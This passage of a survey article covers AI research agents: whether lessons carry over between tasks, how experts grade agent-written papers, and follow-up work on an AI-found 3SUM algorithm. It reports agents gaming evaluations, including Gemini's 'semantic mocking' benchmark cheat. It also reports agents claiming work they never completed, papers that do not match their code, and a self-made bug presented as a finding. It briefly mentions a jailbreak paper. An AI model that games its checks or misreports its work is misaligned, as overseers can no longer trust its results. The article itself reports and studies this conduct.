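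Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.739, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest, 0.502. Counting only the best of each model's three attempts shrinks the gap between the top and bottom models from 0.237 to 0.122. The weaker models could often find good solutions but did so less reliably.

To measure reuse within a task, the researchers split runs in two near the midpoint. One copy of the agent carried on as normal. The other started again from the same program, without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. The gain from experience is

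Δ_intra = S_exp − S_no-exp

where each S is the score of the next version the agent saves. Later versions don't count because the second agent could by then have rediscovered what it lost.

Over 32 tasks, experience helped six of the seven models. Of those six, LongCat 2.0 gained the most (0.145) and Opus 4.7 the least (0.036). The seventh, Kimi K2.7 Code, did better with its memory on 17 tasks and worse on 10, but its average score fell by 0.013 because a few unfinished versions scored zero.

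Much of what helped was specific to the task. GPT-5.5 had found that one way of sorting numbers was slow, and the copy without that memory immediately used it again. LongCat retained training settings it had already spent time searching for. Memory could also preserve a mistake. DeepSeek had once tried a stronger algorithm for a cryptographic calculation, measured it as slow and given up on it. The copy without that memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the copy with the memory.

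### Taking a lessons file to another task

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues chose one source task from each of four categories. Each model reviewed its own best run on the source task and wrote a short file about what had worked, what had failed and what it would recommend. It then made three attempts at each of 19 other tasks, using the file from the same category and nothing else from the earlier run. The gain is

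Δ_inter = S⁽⁺⁾ − S⁽⁰⁾

where S⁽⁺⁾ is the score with the lessons and S⁽⁰⁾ is the score from the original runs without them.

| Model | Change in average of three runs | Change in best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat 2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

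Kimi, the seventh model, improved on average but not in its best runs.

Some of these changes, including the losses, are small enough to be luck, but the three largest gains are probably real. The best of three runs is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the gap between a model's average and best scores roughly shows how much its runs vary. By that estimate, the standard error on the change in the average is at least 0.02 for Gemini and LongCat and nearly 0.04 for DeepSeek. The results also depend heavily on one source task, a small database, whose lessons went to 12 of the 19 targets.

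DeepSeek's lessons were largely about checking constraints, verifying results and rolling back bad changes. It needed this advice, because in its original runs it had kept only 80% of the best score it reached, the lowest share of any model. Thirteen of its 57 runs without lessons scored zero, compared with none of its runs with lessons. If 13 runs scored 0.41 instead of zero, that alone would produce the whole gain of 0.093.

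One of DeepSeek's files illustrates such lessons. It came from a task that involved choosing training data for a small model. DeepSeek tested its choices on 50 questions and saw a score of 0.52 against a baseline of 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.07. It then spent six rounds pursuing an improvement that did not exist. In the file, DeepSeek recommends measuring the noise before trusting any result, and questioning basic assumptions after four different strategies have failed. It also attributes the small model's loss of earlier knowledge to the fixed training settings. DeepSeek could not change those settings, so it never tested this explanation, but the advice about noise is sound whether or not the explanation is correct.

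With this file, DeepSeek's average on a task about serving a language model to users rose by 0.26. Its best run rose by 0.66, so the other two runs together gained only about 0.12.

Opus 4.7 had less success carrying over a caching trick, which stores answers so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. It spent six rounds applying the trick to a program that measures how different two strings are, without accounting for the fact that caching only helps when inputs repeat. Most of the pairs of strings were unique, so the program rarely needed a stored answer and the caching just slowed it down.

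Gemini carried over a way to cheat, which it had written down as a transferable technique called "semantic mocking." On a task to speed up SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint called a hash, its program computed the hash during the warm-up and returned the stored answer once the timer was running. Gemini's best score on the task rose by 0.620, although its program computed hashes no faster than before. Averaged over 19 tasks, this result adds 0.033 to Gemini's change in best score. Without it, the +0.003 in the table would be about −0.03. A test of reuse therefore needs a sound verifier as much as the original search does.

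The researchers also tried building lessons into the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 studied LongCat's runs on three tasks and wrote general rules, such as restoring the best version before finishing and trying a bigger change when the score stalls. LongCat's average rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks in the same category. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 from the same rules. The rules produced no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

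### Whose lessons, and in what form

Written lessons worked better than access to the source workspace they were drawn from. For Opus, GPT-5.5 and GLM, lessons raised the average score by 0.035, while access to the complete workspace lowered it by 0.007. The agents had to decide when to open the workspace and what to read in it, so they may have made less use of it than of the lessons.

Details of past attempts seem to matter more when an agent stays on the same task, because it can reuse exact settings that would be mostly unhelpful on a new one. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of managing an agent's memory over 50 or 100 attempts. Compared with dropping the oldest attempts, keeping a short digest of every attempt, which the agent could expand to the full record, improved results by 8.6%. A single running summary improved them by only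 0.3%.

Li and colleagues also had GLM and LongCat swap lessons. GLM gained 0.040 with its own lessons but lost 0.012 with LongCat's. LongCat lost 0.021 with its own and 0.049 with GLM's. The researchers conclude that lessons have to suit the model that uses them. But LongCat's lessons did not help LongCat either, so it may just be bad at both writing and using lessons, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

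If lessons work best for the model that wrote them, a colleague or a different model could not rely on them, however much they helped the author. Evidence from human writers suggests that this problem is not general, and that a good explanation can help a reader very different from its author. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), instructions written by people improved every agent tested, and they worked better than the instructions agents wrote for themselves.

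Some researchers are trying to make agents' lessons easier to reuse. *Skill Transfer* (2026) repeatedly tests a strong agent's instructions on a weaker agent and edits only the text. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) stores each shared result separately from its interpretation, along with the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and links to the evidence. Such a record for the caching trick would have included whether the inputs repeated.

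### A placebo for lessons

The comparison in *Beyond Final Scores* had no placebo group. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) included one in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, released in November. They first gave five agents sequences of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and the other started fresh every time.

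Experience mostly saved time. A quarter of the way through a task, the five experienced agents' best solutions scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of their counterparts without experience. By the end, the lead was 1.2 points. With experience, Kimi K3 reached a first working solution in 9.5 minutes instead of 18.7. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly ahead, by 7.6 points, and no experienced agent improved more after its first solution than its counterpart without experience did.

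In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), agents that wrote robot programs had a 40.0% success rate on eight new tasks when they had a library of skills from earlier tasks, compared with 21.3% without it. These agents could reuse old code as well as lessons, and code can be useful without any insight.

Qin and colleagues ran a separate test on four energy forecasting tasks, in which fresh agents received only written cards. Each card contained a claim, its evidence, its scope and the conditions under which it fails. Compared with no cards, relevant cards raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 5.0. Cards from an unrelated series of tasks raised the scores by 14.9 and 4.8 points. The two stronger models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained almost nothing from the relevant cards.

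With so few tasks, the exact figures mean little. The unrelated cards may also have contained advice that applied, since at least some came from other forecasting problems. But the similar gains suggest that the improvement did not come from the specific content of the relevant cards, and the same could be true of part of DeepSeek's 0.093.

In one case, the content of the cards clearly mattered. An agent forecasting solar power read cards suggesting a repeating pattern plus a correction. It checked the new data before using the idea, found that the pattern repeated about every 288 steps rather than every 96, and adjusted the model. Its first attempt had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated cards, and its final error was 0.41, compared with 0.48. The researchers picked this case because it was easy to interpret, so it shows that such reuse can happen but not how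 often.

### Sound rules in the wrong place

A correct lesson from one task can still hurt performance on the next. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) let four self-improving systems practice on scientific data, froze what they had learned, and tested them on 20 new modeling tasks. Different practice sets produced 24 trained versions of the systems. Half of them got worse overall, with changes in score ranging from −3.3% to +2.6%. Even the best versions did worse than before practice on at least eight tasks.

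One system, HyperAgents, had learned to submit the simplest model whenever several scored within one standard error of the best, which is a reasonable guard against overfitting. But on a task to predict carbon dioxide flows from the weather, it had only three years of data for validation, and the standard errors were so large that a very crude model counted as tied with the best. Two of its three runs submitted the historical average for the month and time of day, which ignores the weather. All three runs scored lower than every run from before the training.

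Another system, EvoScientist, learned from chemistry tasks that validation should imitate the final test. This helped on two physics tasks that required predictions beyond the observed range, because most of its runs then validated by predicting forward in the same way. Its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541, while its chemistry score did not change. EvoScientist's rule probably transferred better than HyperAgents' rule about what to submit, because EvoScientist had to look at the new task first to apply it.

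The same distinction helps explain other results. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents gained mainly from general working habits, with only 5.5% of the gains coming from specific algorithmic strategies. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), researchers kept only lessons that people had verified as correct. In four of five setups, agents with these lessons still did no better on new tasks than agents without any, because the lessons were too closely tied to the original steps.

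An agent can overapply even a general habit. After Opus 5 ran out of time on one task with nothing to submit, it adopted a rule of producing a valid answer within about three minutes on every task. It never missed a submission again, but over the next two tasks it made only 4 valid attempts, compared with 15 for the fresh agent, and its results were worse. Other programs slowed the machine during these runs, so the new habit may not be the only cause.

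Lessons from one task help most when a later task involves the same kind of problem. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen ones by 9 to 17 percentage points, but only where the same kinds of failure recurred. *LegoSR* (2026), a system that searches for equations, attaches each lesson to a condition the agent can measure before it starts, such as how noisy the data are.

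### Agents that share as they work

In March 2025, Schmidgall and Moor introduced *AgentRxiv*, a server where groups of agents could post papers and search other groups' papers. In newer systems, agents share smaller pieces of work, including failures. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents work on one problem for nearly 12 days using a shared record of 1,703 contributions. The best method built, directly or indirectly, on 145 entries in that record. This shows extensive reuse, but it doesn't show that sharing improved the result, because there was no matching group of agents that worked without sharing.

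Smaller comparisons suggest that sharing records can help agents. Lange and colleagues found that two agents with a shared memory progressed faster and reached higher average scores than two without one, over three runs of each setup. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents without shared records found separate improvements that they could not combine, but the researchers had also reduced the number of agents, which may have contributed to the result.

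*Athanor* (2026) gives the clearest example of one agent's explanation changing what others did. Four agents were training language models, and one worked out that its models lost most of their points by getting stuck in repetition. It changed how the models generated practice answers, which reduced the number of loops from 86 to 18, and wrote up the diagnosis with the code. All four agents were using the change within six hours. The agents had written no notes for one another until the operator told them that the team's result was what counted.

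Sharing failures can also narrow what later agents try. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary papers with packages that include code, raw results and abandoned attempts. On five open-ended tasks, the records of failure sped up progress but sometimes kept a capable agent from looking beyond what earlier runs had tried.

### Why a reusable lesson need not be new

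Li and colleagues also checked how original the agents' solutions were. They took the best of three solutions for every model and task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories using the code changes and the agents' own records. The largest category, with 111 solutions, was stacking several known optimizations. Others included changing only the settings and swapping in a textbook algorithm. Sixteen solutions exploited the evaluation. The judge had instructions to choose a familiar category when in doubt, and people reviewed every solution it labeled as novel. Three remained:

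- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit for comparing values that needs no spare working bits.
- Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the image was moving, warping the last frame to match and correcting what was left over.
- LongCat 2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible, and found a small set of bits in the normalization layers that acts as a chokepoint for the whole network.

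The true number may be higher, because people rechecked only the solutions labeled as novel, and original solutions that scored below the model's best attempt were left out. But "novel" here means unusual for the task, so a solution can count as novel even if it uses a known method. Ziwei Liu and colleagues, for example, were already synthesizing video frames by moving pixels in 2017.

An insight can be reusable even if it isn't new. DeepSeek's advice to measure the noise first is in statistics textbooks, but it was still worth passing on. GLM's circuit is original but may be useful only to someone who needs that circuit. LongCat's chokepoint could be both new and reusable, since other networks with the same kind of layer may have the same weakness. To find out, someone would have to give the idea to a fresh agent with a different network and see whether it needs fewer flips than an agent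 without the idea.

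## What expert reviewers say of agents' research

A fresh agent can test whether a lesson is useful, but judging whether a result is new, important and well supported usually takes someone who knows the field. Researchers have collected such judgments of agents' work in three ways. Some submitted papers to conferences, where the reviewers did not know which ones an AI had written. Others asked scientists to grade an agent's work on a question from the scientists' own research. Epoch AI, a research group, graded agents by the standard it applies to its own staff.

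### Blind review

The AI Scientist-v2 describes three agent-written manuscripts that its team submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The one-in-three success rate overstates the quality of the agent's papers, because the team had picked the three from a larger batch and workshops accept a larger share of papers than the main conference does. The team also reviewed the papers itself and judged none good enough for the main conference.

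In May 2025, Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its agent Zochi for the main proceedings. The paper presents a way to get around a model's safety rules by exploring many branching conversations. People helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. They do not say how many papers Intology submitted.

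If reviewers accept one weak paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The ResearchArena papers cost less than $9 each, so 20 of them would cost under $180.

NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, measured how much luck there is in reviewing by giving the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014 and 23% of 882 papers in 2021.

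These rates are worse than they look, because a committee rejects most papers. If two committees each accept 22.5% of papers and disagree about 26%, then the first accepts 13% of all papers that the second rejects, which is more than half of the first committee's acceptances. Two committees that each accepted 22.5% at random would disagree about 35% of papers, so the real ones did only a little better than chance.

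Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked at how often the papers had been cited. Review scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers but related to them among rejected papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If this still holds, a rejection is stronger evidence that an agent's paper is poor than an acceptance is that it is good.

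AI reviewers are cheaper but have their own weaknesses. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, for example, barely distinguished accepted from rejected papers written by humans. For *On the Limits and Opportunities of AI Reviewers*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Their method splits each review into single criticisms so that an expert can check each one separately. Comparing only the scores would hide the fact that two reviewers can give a paper the same score for quite different reasons.

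### Grading by people who studied the same question

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They take the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

In August 2026, they reported on two such questions, both from papers submitted to NeurIPS that year. The first, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Their predictions get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The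 agent had to design an alarm for this that works without knowing the right answers, and explain why the alarm depends on a feature particular to these models.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each had $3,000 of model credit, GPU time, full internet access and six days, including a one-day extension. Apart from granting the extension, the researchers stepped in only to fix setup problems and to ask for a more readable final draft.

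| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but no agent did. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues sort the agents' later failures into five kinds.

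The first was poor judgment about what would count as good evidence. The agent studying personality chose five traits by hand, such as cheerful and formal. It measured each trait by counting how many of the model's words came from a list typical of that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the count could rise even if the model had picked up little more than vocabulary.

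The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. They had to get AI reviews of their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. One AI review pointed out that testing six hand-designed statistics could not prove that no better one exists. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. David Africa, an author of the personality paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

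The agents did not start over when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but spent them on a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offer no advantage. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they required a paper and gave no option to report that the attempt had failed.

Fourth, the agents misjudged their time and money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished with almost two thirds of its model credit unspent.

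Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

#### What the reviewers found useful

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called its main conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that none could work. But Nguyen also wrote that, in the reviewer's own experience, the signals the agent tested do not work. An expert therefore believed the agent's narrow negative finding, which could save others from trying those signals. The broader claim could do harm by discouraging people from trying different ones.

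The agent also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence. Nguyen thought it was either the same as one published method or part of another. The alarm's AUC was 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real data, and guessing would give 0.5.

The personality agent had one surprising result. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, and the model picked up the style without the bad behavior. Africa thought this was significant, but also wrote that small, poorly justified training sets were probably largely why the agent failed to produce bad behavior. If so, the result would disappear with more data, a possibility the agent did not rule out.

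Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. One agent even ran a fair test against a rival method, and the result overturned the agent's own main claim.

#### How far to trust two reviews

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Africa, for example, noted that the agent's paper missed the point of the original study, which was to connect personality traits to a theory the agent had not been told about. Africa marked this comment as one to leave out of a real review, but it may still have influenced the score.

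The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews. They have published the full logs for only one of the two runs because the original paper for the other run is not yet public.

Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because several of the problems, such as the page count and the unspent credit, are plain facts. Agents also did badly on a computer-scored test of the same kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported in October that agents trying to match an improvement from a paper they had never seen reached at most 15% of its gain.

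To see whether the harness was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its budget too quickly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars of that for writing. It did find a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But the researchers said its experiments were again too small and its contribution was not new. They do not report a score from the original authors for this run.

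Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Models released since August may do better.

### Letting scientists set the direction

An agent that chooses its own approach can fail because the idea was bad or because it carried out a good idea badly. In October, *Into the Unknown* separated these causes by having scientists supply the idea. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. They believed each follow-up was unpublished and would deserve publication if done well. They also specified what a successful paper would have to show, and the agents saw these criteria in advance, along with the original paper, code and data.

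In one project, the agent had to improve SNAP, a method for calculating the forces between atoms, by replacing its hand-designed description of an atom's surroundings with a learned one. At a minimum, the new version had to match the old one's accuracy on the metal tantalum. The best outcome was to reach that accuracy with half the training data and be similarly efficient on three other metals. About half of the projects had no baseline to beat, such as one to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output becomes wrong.

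Nine agents attempted every project. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked whether each submission was honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions. None of the 135 submissions passed all three checks.

| Agent's model | Submissions that passed every honesty check (of 15) | Average share of the scientists' requirements met | Submissions that met at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) |
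|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44% | 0 |

The zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because a submission fails if it misses one requirement. If a project had 20 independent requirements and an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 3% of the time. The most common fault, in 128 submissions, was inadequate files or records, such as a missing plan that the agent should have saved before running its tests. That makes a paper harder to check, but its conclusion may still be right. The judge found that 83 submissions missed a scientific target and the other 52 failed for other reasons.

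The honesty failures are more serious. In 90 submissions, the paper did not match its code, and 68 submissions claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some of these failures were careless. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but left one of the settings out of its launch script. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but the program used the same incomplete list, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete when four planned runs had never started.

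On the SNAP project, GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat the old one when trained on 80% of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. It also did worse on the other three metals. The agent acknowledged this and wrote the paper anyway, which the researchers count as a failure to backtrack. A well-documented negative result could still help someone considering the same replacement. It would count as progress for a scientist who wanted to know whether the new method was better, but not for one who wanted a method that works.

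An agent's longer runs did not get better grades than its shorter ones. This is only weak evidence about whether extra time helps, since harder projects may also take longer.

#### Checking the judge against the scientists

The original authors each read three of the AI-written papers without knowing which agent had written which. Using Kim and colleagues' method, the researchers split the authors' comments into individual criticisms and checked whether the judge had reached the same verdict. When asked about major weaknesses, the authors made 133 criticisms. The grading criteria covered 94% of them, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. For criticisms about scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%.

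This comparison shows how often the judge missed a fault but not how often it reported one that wasn't there, because a judge that flagged everything would agree with every criticism. The judge also runs on the same model as the highest-scoring agent, so it may be lenient toward work in its own style. The authors did not check this, because none of the papers they read came from that agent.

### Grading by an employer's standard

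Epoch AI asked whether it could use an agent's work in place of an employee's. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score is the share of the criteria for human work that the output meets (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). At 100%, Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

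The 65% of criteria that the models met may have been the easier ones, so they didn't necessarily do 65% of the job. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. An employee who submitted any of this work would have had to redo or revise it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, again graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap that does not appear in Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two are roughly tied. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. The failure to meet the employee standard is partly a result of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Before the October report, it had dropped a chart-making task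 because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In an example of this last weakness from October, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It should have concluded that the token limit needed raising, but it presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do, which would have misled anyone who relied on it.

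### Faulty reviews and faulty research

Some of the disagreement between these methods comes from the reviewing and would remain even if the agents were better. A blind reviewer can't tell how many papers the developer discarded and often doesn't see the code. An author who reviews an agent's attempt may prefer the original paper's approach. A sound result can fail under strict criteria because a file is missing.

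Other faults are clearly in the research, because people can confirm them without relying on anyone's taste. Examples include the four missing runs, the 22% of runs without an answer, and a claim that no signal can work, made after testing only a few. In all three projects with expert grading, agents drew conclusions that their experiments could not support and were too easily satisfied with their own work. In the shadow evaluations, the agents set up their own reviewers, which mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. *Into the Unknown* reports lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs its researchers inspected. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

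Nguyen and the experts who read the MLS-Bench submissions saw mostly familiar methods under new descriptions, which people can check against the literature. Whether a question was worth asking is more a matter of opinion. In November, Hall and Myers (2026) reported in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' early hypotheses impressed the reviewers, but their experiments did not. These findings may differ partly because designing a study is easier than carrying it through several days of disappointing results.

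The graders also compared the agents with very good human work. The two NeurIPS submissions took months of work, while the agents had six days. A fairer test would give human researchers the same question and six days, then have experts grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. Some of the human papers would probably fail too, and the experts' comments would show whether they failed for the same reasons as the agents' papers.

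## What other researchers have done with agents' results

Reviewers can only predict whether anyone will use an agent's paper, but a few weeks after its release, people can see whether other researchers have simplified its argument, extended it to new cases or used it to solve another problem. This is close to what "reusable insight" means, because someone other than the original agent has to build something new. The best examples come from mathematics and the theory of algorithms, where AI systems settled several famous questions in the fall of 2026.

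### Two old speed limits

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For n points, the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only tiny speedups, and most experts came to believe that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

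In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes on why people believed this. Many researchers had tried and failed to find faster methods, and for each problem, they knew of 15 to 20 others that would become easier if it did. Beyond these two reasons, Gasarch offered only a personal opinion.

On October 5, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved both beliefs in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* by proving that about n^1.9992 steps are enough for 3SUM and about n^2.9995 for APSP. An internal Claude model had found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic schemes, but it found a faster way to solve the problem whose difficulty the schemes relied on. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input.

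The improvement in score is almost nothing, but other researchers wanted the idea behind it. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n². The new method would need a list of about 10^376 numbers to halve the work, even ignoring hidden constants that the paper calls enormous.

### How the algorithm saves work

Suppose there are two groups of N people, a set of D clubs, and a list of pairs with one person from each group. The problem is to count the clubs each pair has in common. Checking the pairs one at a time takes D steps per pair. Multiplying two tables of memberships gives the answer for all N² possible pairs at once, but takes at least N² steps. If the list has N²/√D pairs, neither method takes fewer than N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063.

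It does this by letting different pairs share intermediate results. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give the clearest version. With two clubs, the answer for one pair is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, where each p is 1 or 0 depending on whether the first person belongs to that club, and each q does the same for the second person. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then

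Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

where j runs from 1 to 3. The left side has seven multiplications and the right side only two, so this looks like a step backward. But the x's and y's cancel, which means they can be any numbers at all. Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products inside the sum also appears in the formulas for other pairs, k pairs in total. Only the last product belongs to a single pair. If every pair is on the list, the cost per pair is 1 + 6/k multiplications, which is less than two once k is above 6. With more clubs, the algorithm splits them into halves and applies the rule again, and it skips any product that no pair on the list needs.

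Researchers had already proved that a fast method for the club problem would give fast methods for 3SUM and APSP. They took this as evidence that the club problem was hard. When it turned out to be easier than expected, the same proofs gave faster algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list dozens of problems that can now be solved faster as a result, including a standard one for comparing RNA structures. But a faster method for 3SUM doesn't necessarily speed up problems that are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM. Finding three points on a line is one of these, and nobody knows yet whether there is a faster way to do it.

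### Six weeks of follow-up

Alman and Vassilevska Williams were the first to build on the model's work. Anthropic showed them the algorithm in September, under a confidentiality agreement and with an offer of payment. They kept the algorithm's core but presented it differently, and replaced the model's link from the club problem to the others with links from the literature. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure that answers one query at a time, which refuted three more conjectures. With Claude's help, they found slightly better exponents but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated. An internal Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

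The two had tried something similar before with a different family of matrix formulas and failed, so they could identify what made the difference. The model used a formula, published by Arnold Schönhage in 1981, that is unusually sparse and in which many outputs share intermediate products.

Karingula and Lovett posted their simplified proof nine days later. They worked with a large swarm of AI agents and accepted worse exponents to get a shorter argument. In *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions*, Majdoddin (2026) used Claude models to work on two questions that the first paper had left open, and lowered the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945. For 3SUM, that makes the saving in the exponent about seven times as large.

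The most informative follow-up came on November 17, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026). They suspected that matrix multiplication was the wrong tool for 3SUM because the problem is about lists of numbers, not tables. They treated each number as the set of positions of the 1s in its binary form. If two sets don't overlap, adding their numbers involves no carrying and simply merges the sets, as when 101 plus 010 makes 111 (5 + 2 = 7). The problem is then to determine whether two non-overlapping sets merge into a given third one. Most pairs do overlap, so the algorithm repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random until the right pair probably doesn't. It checks for merges using a known method for merging sets, trimmed to compute only the requested outputs.

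The solution takes about five pages. It also works for k-SUM, a harder problem that asks whether any k numbers in a list add up to zero. Chan and colleagues beat the conjectured speed limit for every odd k, although Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed k-SUM among the problems their method could not speed up. Chan and colleagues kept the principle of doing only the part of a shared calculation that the requested answers need, and replaced almost everything else. That fits the definition of a reusable insight better than any benchmark result so far.

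Few of these techniques were new on their own. The model had adapted matrix methods from the early 1980s, and the trimmed method for sets dates from 2010. The experts who read agents' benchmark submissions complained that the agents only recombined known techniques, but recombining them can evidently matter a great deal.

Chan and colleagues also mention an AI-generated solution posted online. Lean had verified it, and it seemed to use the same idea about sets, but it had no human-written explanation. Anyone who wanted to apply the idea elsewhere would first have had to extract it from the proof.

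### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

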